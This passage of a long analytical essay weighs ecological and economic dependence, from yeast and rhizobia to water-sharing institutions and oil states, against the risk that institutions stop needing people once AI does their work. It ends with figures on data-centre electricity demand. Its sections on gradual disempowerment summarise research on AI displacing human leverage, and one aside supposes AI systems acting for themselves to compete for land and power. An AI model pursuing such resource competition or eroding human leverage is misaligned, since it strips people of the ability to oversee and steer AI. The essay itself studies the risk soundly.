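The fraction in the middle represents the supply of the amino acid that a strain can't make. It is close to 0 when there is almost none and close to 1 when there is plenty. κ is the amount of the amino acid that brings the fraction to one half, and is unrelated to the fitness ratio in Chesson's condition. The bracket (1 − *T* − *L*) is the room left after both strains have drawn on the sugar and everything else they share, on a scale where 1 is completely full. Dilution removes each strain at the rate δ.

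Hoek and colleagues let the strains differ in only two ways. They set *r*₁ = 1 and *r*₂ = 0.925, because strain L was about 7.5% less fit when amino acids were plentiful, and β = 2, because strain T seemed to supply more than it received. The other values are κ = 0.12 and δ = 0.5. The table gives the sizes at which growth balances loss. The "alone" columns give the baseline sizes without interaction.

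| *a* | T alone | T together | L alone | L together | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Both die |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.15 | They survive only together |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.17 | Both gain |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.17 | L gains, T loses |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 | Both lose |
| 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0 | T excludes L |

When *a* = 0.10, strain T alone in an empty well would grow at 0.10/0.22 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 it loses to dilution, so it dies out. With strain L present at 0.15, the fraction rises to 0.25/0.37 = 0.68. The two strains leave 0.74 of the room free, so T grows at 0.68 × 0.74 = 0.50, just enough to offset its loss to dilution.

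As tryptophan becomes easier to get, strain L's help loses value, but each unit of strain L still uses as much sugar. At *a* = 1, strain T already gets 1/1.12, or 89%, of the growth that unlimited tryptophan would allow, so strain L could add at most the remaining 11%. With these parameters, strain L disappears once *a* passes about 0.73, although it could live at those levels by itself.

A partnership in which both sides depend on each other can also fail because it starts too small. At *a* = 0.10, if each strain starts at 0.02 instead of 0.11 and 0.15, strain T grows at (0.12/0.24) × 0.96 = 0.48, still below 0.5. Strain L grows no faster, so both die out. Likewise, in the wells with poor liquid, cultures that began too small or too lopsided died out, while larger ones with the same strains and food survived.

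In the row where both strains gain, strain T does better with strain L than without it, but would do better still with about 40% less of it. When strain T is held at its size of 0.14, it needs a growth rate of 0.50 to avoid shrinking. Without strain L, it grows at only 0.48. With 0.10 of strain L, it grows at 0.51, and with 0.17, the amount the equations settle on, it grows at 0.50. Mutual dependence can therefore protect a partner from being eliminated without protecting it from being reduced in number, which is the same problem that Lovelock's comparison to Kew Gardens had.

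The total number of cells gives little warning that one of the two strains is about to vanish. After a disturbance in poor liquid, the ratio of the strains recovers quickly and the total recovers slowly. In rich liquid, the total recovers faster than the ratio. In wells with 32 and 256 micromoles, the total soon returned to its usual level, but the ratio still hadn't settled after five days.

All these results come from two strains whose niches overlap almost completely, which is unusual among natural partners. Their nearly identical needs neither prevented a partnership nor created one. When Hoek and colleagues reduced the overlap in their model, both strains gained under a wider range of conditions. The model gets one detail wrong: it predicts that at high concentrations strain T will be more numerous than strain L when each grows alone, but in the wells strain L was more numerous. It still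 gets the order of the outcomes right, which is what matters for the argument about shared needs.

### When does it pay to help?

The yeast strains leaked amino acids because genetic engineers had made them overproduce. Most organisms could keep more for themselves, so biologists have to explain why some don't. The review *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* describes two ways help can last over evolutionary time. The helper may benefit too, or the benefits may go to its close relatives. Help that does the helper more harm than good in the long run can last only if it goes to relatives, so it can't last between unrelated species. One species can depend heavily on another that does nothing for its sake.

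The biologist Gilbert Roberts gave a condition for the first route in 2005. As Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperating to show that you care*, restate it, an organism should help when

*sb* > *c*,

where *c* is what the help costs, *b* is what the other party gains and *s* is the helper's stake in the other party. With a stake of 0.5, helping pays whenever the benefit is more than twice the cost. The formula generalises Hamilton's rule, the standard account of why animals help their kin, which has genetic relatedness in the place of *s*. The two parties' stakes need not be equal. I may depend on you far more than you depend on me, and then I should be willing to pay much more for your welfare than you would for mine.

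A stake can also be negative, as it is between the two farmers at the well. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) illustrates both kinds with a Ferris wheel. Two people in the same car rise and fall together, but when two people sit in opposite cars, one goes up as the other goes down.

*Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (Stewart, Pilgrim and Raihani, 2024) extends the rule to harmful actions. An action is worthwhile if its direct effect on the actor, plus *s* times its effect on the other party, is greater than zero. The table applies this to four actions, first with a stake of 0.5 and then with a stake of −0.5.

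| Action | Effect on me | Effect on you | My total if *s* = 0.5 | My total if *s* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I pay 2 to give you 6 | −2 | +6 | +1 | −5 |
| I gain 4 and you gain 6 | +4 | +6 | +7 | +1 |
| I gain 4 and you lose 6 | +4 | −6 | +1 | +7 |
| I pay 2 to make you lose 6 | −2 | −6 | −5 | +1 |

A negative stake is dangerous, as the last row shows, because a rival may accept a loss to hurt me when my loss comes back to it as a gain. The third row should worry anyone who relies on mutual dependence for protection. In that row, I have a positive stake in you and still come out ahead by taking 4 while you lose 6. I would stop benefiting only if my stake exceeded two-thirds. So a partner that needs me only a little will avoid pointless harm but may still harm me if it gains enough by doing so.

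Stakes change with circumstances. They rise when a partner is hard to replace, and Stewart and colleagues note that local scarcity can push them below zero. A party that decides how to act can also misjudge its stake, so two people who would benefit from each other's success may fight because neither has noticed. Natural selection involves no such estimate, since it favours whatever actually left more descendants.

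### Stopping a partner from taking without giving

Even when both sides gain from a partnership, one may gain more by accepting what the other supplies and giving nothing back. Biologists have studied this problem most closely in legumes, the plant family that includes clover, beans and peas. Legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings called nodules. The rhizobia turn nitrogen gas from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them sugars made by photosynthesis. This conversion takes a lot of energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to reproduce.

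If one strain filled all the nodules on a plant, its fate would depend on the plant's, but usually several strains live on the same roots. In a simple example, a plant has ten nodules, and the bacteria in each use 1 unit of energy to fix nitrogen. Each nodule's nitrogen lets the plant make 5 more units of sugar, which it divides evenly among all ten. When all ten fix nitrogen, each receives 5 units and nets 4. A nodule that stops still receives 4.5 units and uses no energy, so it does better by stopping, even though all of them would starve if they all stopped. The bacteria share an interest in the plant's health, but each strain gets too little of the benefit from its own nitrogen to have a reason to contribute.

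Plants have two possible remedies, partner choice and sanctions. In partner choice, an organism associates with good partners and avoids bad ones. A sanction punishes a bad partner after the association has begun. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, a review, separates the two by whether the nodule has formed yet. Legumes form more and larger nodules with some strains than with others, but they can't reliably recognise and exclude bacteria that will fix no nitrogen. Partner choice also can't stop bacteria from changing their behaviour once they are inside. In the example, if the plant halved the sugar it gave to any idle nodule, that nodule would be left with 2.25 units instead of 4.5. A working nodule would have 4, so the bacteria would do better by fixing nitrogen.

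In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether soybeans limit the reproduction of rhizobia, the bacteria in their root nodules, when the bacteria stop supplying nitrogen. They kept normally cooperative rhizobia from fixing nitrogen by replacing the air around the roots with a mixture of argon and oxygen. With only about 0.03% nitrogen left, fixation fell to roughly 1% of normal. They tried this on whole plants, on one half of a divided root system and on single nodules, and compared the bacteria with others of the same strain in ordinary air. The bacteria that couldn't fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could.

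It seems unlikely that the bacteria ran short of nitrogen themselves. Kiers and colleagues calculated that even 1% of the usual rate of nitrogen fixation would have let the bacteria quadruple their numbers in the ten days of the single-nodule experiment. They also found a probable mechanism. Within 48 hours, the idle nodules had become less permeable to oxygen, and the oxygen level inside them had dropped.

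Later work supports the basic finding in other legumes. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, used both the argon method and bacteria with a defective nitrogen-fixing enzyme, and report that the plant shuts down the functions of the partnership and switches on its defences. Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, split the roots of pea plants and found that the sanctions depend on a comparison of nodules across the whole root system. How a strain fares therefore depends on which other strains the plant has, since the best available strain on one plant may be the worst on another.

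Bacteria that fix a moderate amount of nitrogen and keep the rest of their energy for themselves may be a bigger threat than bacteria that fix none. The argon method can't imitate them, because the enzyme keeps using energy even when there is no nitrogen to fix. Oono, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *How do less-expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, gave common beans two almost identical strains, one on each half of the roots. One strain fixed less nitrogen for the energy it used and stored more of a fatty reserve that helps rhizobia survive and reproduce.

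Without added nitrate, the average nodule weighed 4.3 milligrams with the better strain and 3.1 with the mediocre one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With plenty of nitrate, the weights were 1.9 and 1.6, and Oono and colleagues could not detect a difference. But nitrate also cut the reserve in each cell of the mediocre strain from 0.17 to 0.08 picograms, which removed much of what the strain had gained by holding back. They couldn't say which effect mattered more. Sanctions clearly work against partners that give nothing, but it is much less clear that they work against those that give slightly too little, especially when the plant can get nitrogen elsewhere.

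### When the soil supplies the nitrogen

Nitrogen fertilizer affects a legume the way free amino acid affected the yeast. The plant grows better without its bacteria, so they benefit it less, but they still need carbon from it. Unlike the yeast, the plant can reduce how much it supplies.

Friel and Friesen (2019), in *Legumes Modulate Allocation to Rhizobial Nitrogen Fixation*, measured how much a legume cuts back its support for rhizobia when it gets more nitrogen from elsewhere. They grew barrel medic, a small relative of alfalfa, for four weeks with either 8 or 80 milligrams of nitrogen per litre of water. The higher dose cut the number of nodules by 77% and their total mass by 95%. At the low dose, plants with rhizobia grew 135% more shoot than plants without them. At the high dose, the rhizobia made no detectable difference. The plant had almost stopped feeding them, so they didn't become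 parasites.

The amount of sugar the plant can spare also matters. At the low dose of nitrogen, doubling the light doubled the mass of nodules, presumably because the plant had more sugar to exchange for nitrogen. At the high dose, extra light had no significant effect on nodule mass, because even a plant with sugar to spare did not need to exchange it for nitrogen that it could take up through its roots.

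A legume can reduce the partnership when nitrogen is plentiful, but it may not be able to simply resume it when nitrogen is scarce, because over decades the bacteria change too. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown* (Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of 33 years of fertilizer on clover's bacterial partners. A research station in Michigan has six pairs of 25-square-metre plots. Since 1989, one plot in each pair has received nitrogen at the rates farmers use, and the other has received none. In July 2022 the researchers took 48 soil cores, mixed small amounts of the soil with water and poured the mixture onto clover seedlings in a greenhouse. They gave the seedlings no nitrogen, so the plants had to rely on the bacteria in the soil.

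After eight weeks, the plants with bacteria from fertilized soil had grown 55% less above ground. DNA from the soil and the nodules suggested two possible reasons. The type of *Rhizobium* that usually fills clover nodules was about a third as common in the fertilized field soil, relative to its close relatives. Inside the nodules, a version of the partnership genes that serves the plant badly was more than 28 times as common. Those genes sit on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, so a strain can become a worse partner by picking up a different plasmid.

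Both changes, rarer partners and poorer ones, probably contributed to the loss, but in unknown proportions. Bedwell and colleagues conclude that each accounts for roughly half, which is a generous reading of their figures. In their statistical model, the scarcity of good partners had an effect of 0.44 standard deviations on plant growth. The poor plasmid had an effect of 0.25, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference between the two effects wasn't significant either, but a real difference could easily go undetected with 48 soil cores. A simpler comparison leaves little doubt that the plasmid matters, because plants whose nodules mostly held the poor version were smaller whether or not their soil had received fertilizer.

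The greenhouse plants needed their bacteria as much as clover ever does, but the bacteria from fertilized plots were still poor partners. Removing the fertilizer made the plants depend on bacteria again, but it didn't bring back the good ones. Bedwell and colleagues suggest that adding good rhizobia to the soil might help, though other members of the genus had multiplied in the meantime and might crowd out the newcomers. Because the researchers sampled only the outcome, they can't tell whether the partnership worsened because the plants relaxed their sanctions, because grasses pushed out the clover that sustained the good bacteria, or because the bacteria competed among themselves.

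An earlier experiment found the opposite effect on the bacteria. Simonsen, Han and colleagues fertilized half of 16 small plots in an old field in Ontario for one growing season (*Short-term fertilizer application alters phenotypic traits of symbiotic nitrogen fixing bacteria*, 2015). They isolated 191 strains of rhizobia from nodules that formed in fertilized and unfertilized soil, and tested each strain separately on black medick, a clover-like weed. Plants with strains from fertilized soil made more flowers and fruit.

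When the same team used whole soil instead of single strains, plants did worse with soil from the fertilized plots, as they later did in Michigan. The quality of the individual rhizobia apparently wasn't the cause. Simonsen and colleagues suggest that fertilizer may have harmed helpful fungi, or that strains behave differently in mixtures. Their experiment also differed from the Michigan one in ways that could account for the better strains. It lasted a single season instead of 33 years, and the fertilizer contained phosphorus, potassium and other nutrients as well as nitrogen. A plant that gets more phosphorus, which rhizobia don't supply, can grow faster and may then need more nitrogen, which makes a good partner more valuable.

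That explanation is a guess, but it fits what happened with the yeast. Extra sugar and extra tryptophan are both food, but only extra tryptophan replaces what the partner supplies. Partnerships end when there is an easily obtained substitute for the particular thing the partner supplies, not whenever resources are abundant.

### Partners that became replaceable

Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that use oxygen to release energy from food, look like an exception to this. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago, and the two have depended on each other ever since. Most of the bacterial genes have vanished or moved to the cell's nucleus. A human mitochondrion has only 37 genes, far too few to live outside the cell. Nearly all organisms whose cells have a nucleus still carry mitochondria or a remnant of them.

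In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues searched the genome of *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, and found no sign of a mitochondrion. The gut has little oxygen, so the organism gets its energy by breaking down sugar without it and doesn't need the mitochondrion's best-known function. Many other microbes live the same way but keep a remnant of the mitochondrion, apparently because it helps them make clusters of iron and sulphur that several essential proteins need. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* had acquired genes from bacteria that do this job elsewhere in the cell. A related species has both these genes and a remnant, which suggests that the ancestors acquired the genes before they lost the mitochondrion.

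This is a single known lineage, so it is weak evidence that ancient partnerships tend to break up. But it does show that the risk falls on the partner that cannot replace the other. Over a billion years both partners had become unable to live apart, but only one of them could acquire a substitute. When it did, it no longer needed the other, which still could not live alone.

Tractors replaced horses on American farms within about half a century. Around 1915 the United States had some 26 million horses and mules, and growing their feed took up roughly a quarter of the country's cropland. They competed with people for land, but farmers looked after them because they needed them to pull ploughs and wagons. Early tractors could plough, but most were too clumsy to weed between rows of growing maize or cotton, so many farmers who bought one kept a team of horses for the rest of the work. International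 Harvester's Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could both plough and weed.

By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained. Farmers had bred fewer foals, sold old animals for slaughter and planted food for people on the land that had grown oats, all without any hostility toward the animals. The number of horses later recovered to several million, most of which now belong to people who enjoy riding them.

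## Do people and states that share a resource fight or cooperate?

Two villages that share an aquifer can bargain over the water, agree on limits and punish anyone who breaks them, which farm horses, strains of yeast and species of *Paramecium* could not do. Rivers that cross borders are a good test of whether people do this, because no world government decides who gets the water.

### Rivers that cross borders

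Wolf, Yoffe and Giordano (2003), in *International waters*, set out to collect every reported event of conflict or cooperation between nations over water from 1948 to 1999. They searched news archives and political databases and scored each event from −7, a formal declaration of war over water, to +7, two nations choosing to merge over water (method described in more detail in Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*). They found no event at either extreme.

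| Kind of event | Score | Number of events |
|---|---|---|
| Freshwater treaties and major alliances | +6 | 157 |
| Other agreements and practical support | +3 to +5 | 443 |
| Friendly words | +1 to +2 | 628 |
| Neutral acts | 0 | 96 |
| Hostile words | −1 to −2 | 414 |
| Hostile diplomatic, economic or political acts | −3 to −4 | 56 |
| Military acts | −5 to −6 | 37 |

Of the 1,831 events, 67% were cooperative and 28% hostile. More than half were only talk, friendly or otherwise, and 2% were military. If we count each pair of countries separately, the hostile share drops to 17%, because one treaty may include many countries, while serious clashes usually involve only two.

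A river provides several resources, and sharing some of them is easier than sharing others. Water that one country's farmers use up is gone, but water that turns a turbine flows on, and a flood warning can help everyone downstream. Disputes over the quantity of water, where one country's use can leave less for another, made up 61% of hostile events and 19 of the 21 most violent ones, while the treaties also covered hydropower, water quality and joint management.

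The scores measure hostility between governments better than they measure harm to people. In 1999, herdsmen in a village in Mali refused to let a Mauritanian horseman use their watering hole. He came back with his clansmen, and 13 people died in the attack and the revenge that followed. That event scored −3, the same as breaking a water agreement.

Water scarcity was a poor predictor of hostility between countries. Yoffe and colleagues found no significant link between hostility and the amount of water per person, or a country's reliance on water for farming or electricity. Poor and densely populated countries were somewhat more hostile, as were countries with bad relations in general, but no single factor explained more than about an eighth of the variation. Wolf told an audience at the Wilson Center that dry regions were the most cooperative, because "aridity leads to institutions to help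 manage aridity". The data support only the weaker claim that dry basins were not much less cooperative than most others.

Wolf and colleagues concluded that trouble comes when a basin changes faster than its institutions can adapt. New borders can cause this, and so can a large dam that one country builds without an agreement. When the British Empire and the Soviet Union broke up, for example, rivers that one government had managed were split among several. Among basins with many dams, the average score was 4.2 with a treaty and 2.5 without one. Countries that eventually signed treaties had been no friendlier beforehand than countries that never did, so the treaties probably helped. But the averages exclude only the first treaty in each basin. Later treaties are still counted, each scoring +6, which makes treaties look somewhat more helpful than they were.

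Bernauer and Böhmelt, in *Basins at Risk*, criticised the earlier work for testing one factor at a time and for relying on news sources that changed over the decades. They used events from a uniform set of sources, starting in 1997, and identified 44 basins at risk instead of 29. They also found that different factors mattered most, so the list of warning signs is uncertain. The evidence that war is rare is stronger, because they found nothing they would call a water war in their own data or in two other datasets, including the one with the 21 violent events.

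### Why violence over water is rising anyway

*Water Conflict Chronology 2025 Update* (Shimabuku, Gleick and colleagues, 2025) counts 420 violent events connected with water in 2024, up from 355 in 2023 and 21 in 2010. *Water, war, and peace* (Gleick, 2026) adds later cases, including the bombing of desalination plants in the Middle East and the destruction of dams in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

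These figures are compatible with states sharing rivers peacefully because they cover more than fights between states over water. The chronology in the Pacific Institute's *Water and Peace* includes events in which water was a casualty or a weapon, as well as events in which it triggered the violence. In 2024, water was a casualty in 276 events, a trigger in 152 and a weapon in 24, with some events in more than one group. The chronology would count a missile strike on a pumping station in a war over territory, but Yoffe and colleagues left such attacks out. They also left out disputes within a single country, which made up 63% of the 2024 events. The chronology doesn't record cooperation, so it can't show how often people who share water fight rather than cooperate.

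The 152 triggers are the closest match to the question. In one, refugees from South Sudan fought refugees from the Great Lakes region over drinking water at the Kakuma camp in Kenya, and three people died. Part of the rise since 2010 may come from better reporting, but fights like this one do happen, and they tend to occur where nobody has set up a trusted way to share. CSIS's *What Causes Water Conflict?* notes that analysts generally blame water stress in combination with poor government, inequality and large differences in power, and that few blame it directly.

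### Herders who make rules

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the American ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource freely will ruin it. Suppose ten herders share a pasture. One more cow gives its owner milk worth 10 but eats grass that would have given the village milk worth 15. If all ten herders share that loss equally, the owner loses only 1.5 and gains 8.5 overall, while the village as a whole loses 5. Every herder has the same incentive, as did the bacteria in the legume's ten nodules, so the herders keep adding cows until the pasture fails.

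Hardin thought the solution was private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", but the herders in his example never try to agree on anything. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom reported what real users do. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke it and kept half of each fine. If such an official caught half of the extra cows in Hardin's pasture and fined their owners 20 per cow, an extra cow would cost its owner 10 on average in fines and no longer be profitable.

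Farmers who share an irrigation canal near Valencia, Spain, take turns drawing water. The next farmer is waiting at the gate, so he can tell with almost no effort if his neighbour runs over time. Cities and companies were draining the aquifer they shared under Pasadena, California, until nearly all of them agreed in the 1940s to cut their pumping by the same proportion, and a court made the agreement binding.

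Ostrom found that lasting arrangements had much in common. It was clear who could use the resource, the limits suited local conditions, and the users had a say in the rules. The people who monitored users were users themselves or answered to them. Penalties began small and grew with repeated offences, disputes were easy to settle, and the government let users organise. Large systems were made up of smaller ones. The failed arrangements she studied met few of these conditions. In the Sri Lankan fishing village of Mawelle, fishers took turns with large beach nets, but nobody enforced the legal limit on the number of nets. The number grew until each net earned very little. A rule for taking turns would also do people little good if the owners of AI systems could keep adding copies to the queue.

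Ostrom chose many of her successful cases because they had lasted, so they can't show how often users succeed. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás checked her conditions against 91 later studies and found good support for them. Laboratory work helps separate the effects of talking and punishing. In 1992, Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner had groups of eight students draw money from a common pool that paid less the more they took. Without communication, the groups earned about a fifth of the maximum. One chance to talk raised this to a little over half, and repeated chances to nearly three-quarters. When students could fine each other but not talk, the fines cancelled out most of what they gained. Groups that talked and also chose their own system of fines earned about nine-tenths of the maximum. Researchers have since set language-model agents similar problems.

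This cooperation depends on users being able to watch and hurt each other. A Törbel farmer paid his fine because he needed his neighbours and could not fight the whole village. Ostrom's cases, like Hobbes's argument, depend on people being roughly equal in power. A farmer who could ignore the official would have had little reason to limit his herd.

### Two groups of boys and a water tank

Rules can restrain people whose interests conflict. The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif wanted to know whether changing those interests would change how people felt about each other. In the summer of 1954, he and his colleagues took 22 boys of about eleven to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. The boys were strangers. The researchers posed as camp staff and kept them in two groups that didn't meet for about the first week. The groups named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers.

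The staff then announced a tournament with a trophy, medals and pocket knives for the winners and nothing for the losers, which gave each group a negative stake in the other. Within days the groups were trading insults, burning flags and raiding each other's cabins.

Bringing the boys together for meals and films didn't help, and they threw food during the meals. So Sherif's team gave them problems that neither group could easily solve alone. The staff blocked the camp's water supply, and the boys searched for the fault together. Both groups put in money to rent a film. When a truck that was supposed to fetch food wouldn't start, they pulled it with the rope from their tug-of-war. The hostility faded over several such tasks. By the end, 36% of the Rattlers' friendship choices went to Eagles, up from 6%, and 23% of the Eagles' choices went to Rattlers, up from 8%.

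The boys had needed the same water all along, but they became friendlier only when getting it back took everyone's work. This fits the difference between needing the same thing and needing each other, perhaps too neatly.

Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018), which draws on Sherif's papers, describes an attempt the year before at Middle Grove in New York State. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them. The staff damaged property and tried to make each group blame the other, but the boys worked out that the adults were responsible and stayed friends. Sherif ended the study and published almost nothing about it. At Robbers Cave, he kept the groups apart from the beginning, and the staff adjusted the scores to keep the tournament close. Michael Billig pointed out in 1976 that the camp had a third group, the adults, who were the most powerful and had set up the quarrel.

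Andrew Tyerman and Christopher Spencer (1983) watched English scouts who already knew each other well compete at their annual camp, and found no comparable hostility. So contests for prizes can turn strangers into enemies, but they don't reliably have that effect on people with older ties. The peaceful ending of the earlier experiment also depended on its conditions. Someone who controlled both groups arranged tasks that required everyone, and the boys had no way to make the other group unnecessary.

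### States that live on oil

Governments sometimes find a way to need their people less. A government that lives on taxes has a stake in its citizens' incomes. At a tax rate of 30%, it gets 30 cents of every extra dollar they earn. If a school costs $1 million and raises incomes by $5 million, the government recovers $1.5 million, so even a selfish ruler should build it. At 5%, the government recovers only $250,000, so a selfish ruler should not. This is Roberts's condition *sb* > *c* again, with the tax rate as the stake, *s*.

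Political scientists call a government that lives mainly on outside payments, such as oil revenue, a *rentier state*. In the usual explanation, even a greedy ruler with an oil field gives up taxes because officials would have to find the money, and taxpayers might resist or demand a say in return. Oil revenue lets him avoid that bargain and pay for loyal supporters and police instead.

Michael Ross found support for this in 2001, in data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. States that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and religion. But a country may have had an authoritarian government before it produced oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over time, as far back as 1800, and found no sign that growing oil income made them more authoritarian. In some of their tests, it made them more democratic. Thad Dunning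 (2008) had suggested that oil might do this in unequal countries because the rich may fear democracy less if the government can pay for public services with oil income instead of their wealth.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hold back democracy from about 1980 onward. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. On this reading, oil frees a ruler from depending on his citizens only once the money reaches him. Andersen and Ross chose the later start date after the dispute began, although they had a good historical reason for it.

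David Wiens, Paul Poast and William Clark (2014) examined transitions to democracy and the survival of democracies separately, where earlier tests had combined them. In data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006, dependence on resource income made autocracies less likely to become democratic but had no noticeable effect on whether democracies survived. Norway, a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, fits this pattern. The evidence for a political "resource curse" is therefore fairly good where rulers already face few checks, but weak where governments already answer to voters.

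### If institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this argument from oil to AI and from governments to most of society. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

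AI that can do most human work would weaken people's leverage as both workers and consumers. A strike has no force against a company that can operate without the strikers. Wages make up around 60% of national income in the United States, and consumer spending about 70%. If wages fell sharply, people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. AI systems might also outbid people for land and energy, so necessities could become more expensive even while the economy grew.

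Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would come to depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. The state could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders, with machines that don't. This could happen without any AI system plotting against people, as each company and government hands over a little more work to AI because its rivals are doing the same. People might stay comfortable and lose only their influence, or they might eventually be unable to afford basic needs.

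In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the resource curse, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a closely related argument but pay more attention to the people and companies that control AI. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to automate increasingly senior jobs. Once AI does nearly all the work, they argue, whoever controls it will have as little reason to invest in ordinary people as the ruler of an oil state has. They don't think this is inevitable. They want AI to make ordinary people more productive and to spread widely enough that powerful actors still need them.

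### How far does the comparison with oil hold?

The comparison understates the danger in one way. An oil state that educates its citizens still makes them more productive. The ruler neglects them because he collects little of the gain, so in the school example oil lowers *s* and leaves *b* at 5. AI that does every job better and more cheaply than people would lower *b*. The ruler would then get nothing back from the school even if he took the whole gain in taxes, so no tax reform could restore his reason to build it.

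Oil states also need people to run them. Rulers in the Gulf hire engineers, nurses and sometimes soldiers from abroad, and they have to keep their own security forces loyal. Partly for this reason, many treat citizens generously. Kuwaitis and Qataris pay no income tax on their wages and receive free schooling and health care. This is encouraging for people who mainly fear poverty, but a ruler who pays citizens because he fears a revolt may pay them less once machines can suppress it.

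AI profits also go first to companies rather than to the state, so governments have to tax them, much as they taxed foreign oil companies before nationalisation. If Andersen and Ross are right, governments may keep needing their citizens' taxes until they gain control of those profits. The companies would become independent of citizens sooner, because their customers could increasingly be other companies that use AI.

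Institutions have often needed people's labour without serving them. Slaveholders depended on the people they enslaved. Foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of Qatar's population and do most of its work, yet until reforms in 2020 most of them needed their employer's permission to change jobs. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that scarce labour could lead to serfdom as easily as to freedom. After the fourteenth-century plague, English landlords failed to hold down wages, partly because labourers could leave for better offers. In Russia, where land was plentiful and workers were few, the state helped landlords stop peasants from leaving the land. Being needed helps people if they can refuse to work or go elsewhere, but otherwise it can give those who need them a reason to hold them by force.

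Mass schooling is also an awkward example of states responding to their need for citizens, which is how Kulveit and colleagues present it. Agustina Paglayan, whose 2022 work they cite, argued that states often built school systems after civil wars and uprisings to teach children obedience. Those governments needed people not to rebel, which is different from needing their skills. If machines did all the work but couldn't put down a revolt, governments would still have that reason to school people.

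Institutions also serve many people whose labour they don't need. Most retired people produce little for the market, yet governments in rich countries spend a large part of their budgets on pensions and health care for them. They vote, their children care about them, and nearly everyone expects to be old one day. Farm horses had no comparable protection when machines replaced them. The treatment of retired people is the best evidence that people could keep their standing after their work lost its value, and Norway's experience suggests that rules already in place can survive a windfall. But pensioners have always lived among a majority who could still strike or refuse to serve, and people have always counted the votes and paid out the pensions.

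## What do AI systems need today, and how much of it do people also use or supply?

AI systems still need many people to make their chips, build their data centres and keep the power on, which gives people leverage. But running AI also takes electricity, land and money that people want for other things.

For now, this competition is between people. Companies such as Meta, rather than AI systems themselves, buy the electricity and lease the land, mostly because they expect customers to pay for what the AI produces. A household that loses out to a data centre is losing to a company and its users, who may well include members of that household. Present shortages therefore suggest where AI systems and people might compete if the systems ever acted for themselves, but they are not evidence of how such systems would behave.

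### Electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. This total covers every kind of computing, but use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The agency expected the total to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3% of world demand. By November 2026 its projection had risen to 1,000 terawatt-hours, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

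The world used 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres took about 1.7%. Consumption grew by 3% that year, or some 830 terawatt-hours, and data centres accounted for about 70 of those. The supply of electricity is growing, unlike the fixed daily ration Gause gave his *Paramecium*, and most of the growth still goes to uses other than data centres.

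Competition for electricity is more of a concern locally, because electricity is hard to move over long distances. Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, and *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) cites projections of 9 to 17% for 2030. In Virginia the share is already above 20%. *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (Aldern, 2026) reports that in at least four states, the very largest data centres alone use 10% or more of the electricity sold.

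Better efficiency hasn't stopped this growth. The energy an AI system needs for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and the IEA calculates that answering all the world's ordinary internet searches with simple AI text replies would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. But people are also giving AI more demanding tasks. Making a video or running an AI agent through a long task can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply.

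### Grid connections

A data centre needs a connection to a grid with spare power, and such connections are scarcer than electricity itself. According to Garimella (2026), in *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey’s Electric Bills?*, a power plant takes six to seven years to build, while a data centre takes two to three. PJM, the wholesale power market for 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, expects 70 gigawatts of new demand from large users by 2038. Since 2022, older plants totalling 15 gigawatts of capacity have closed.

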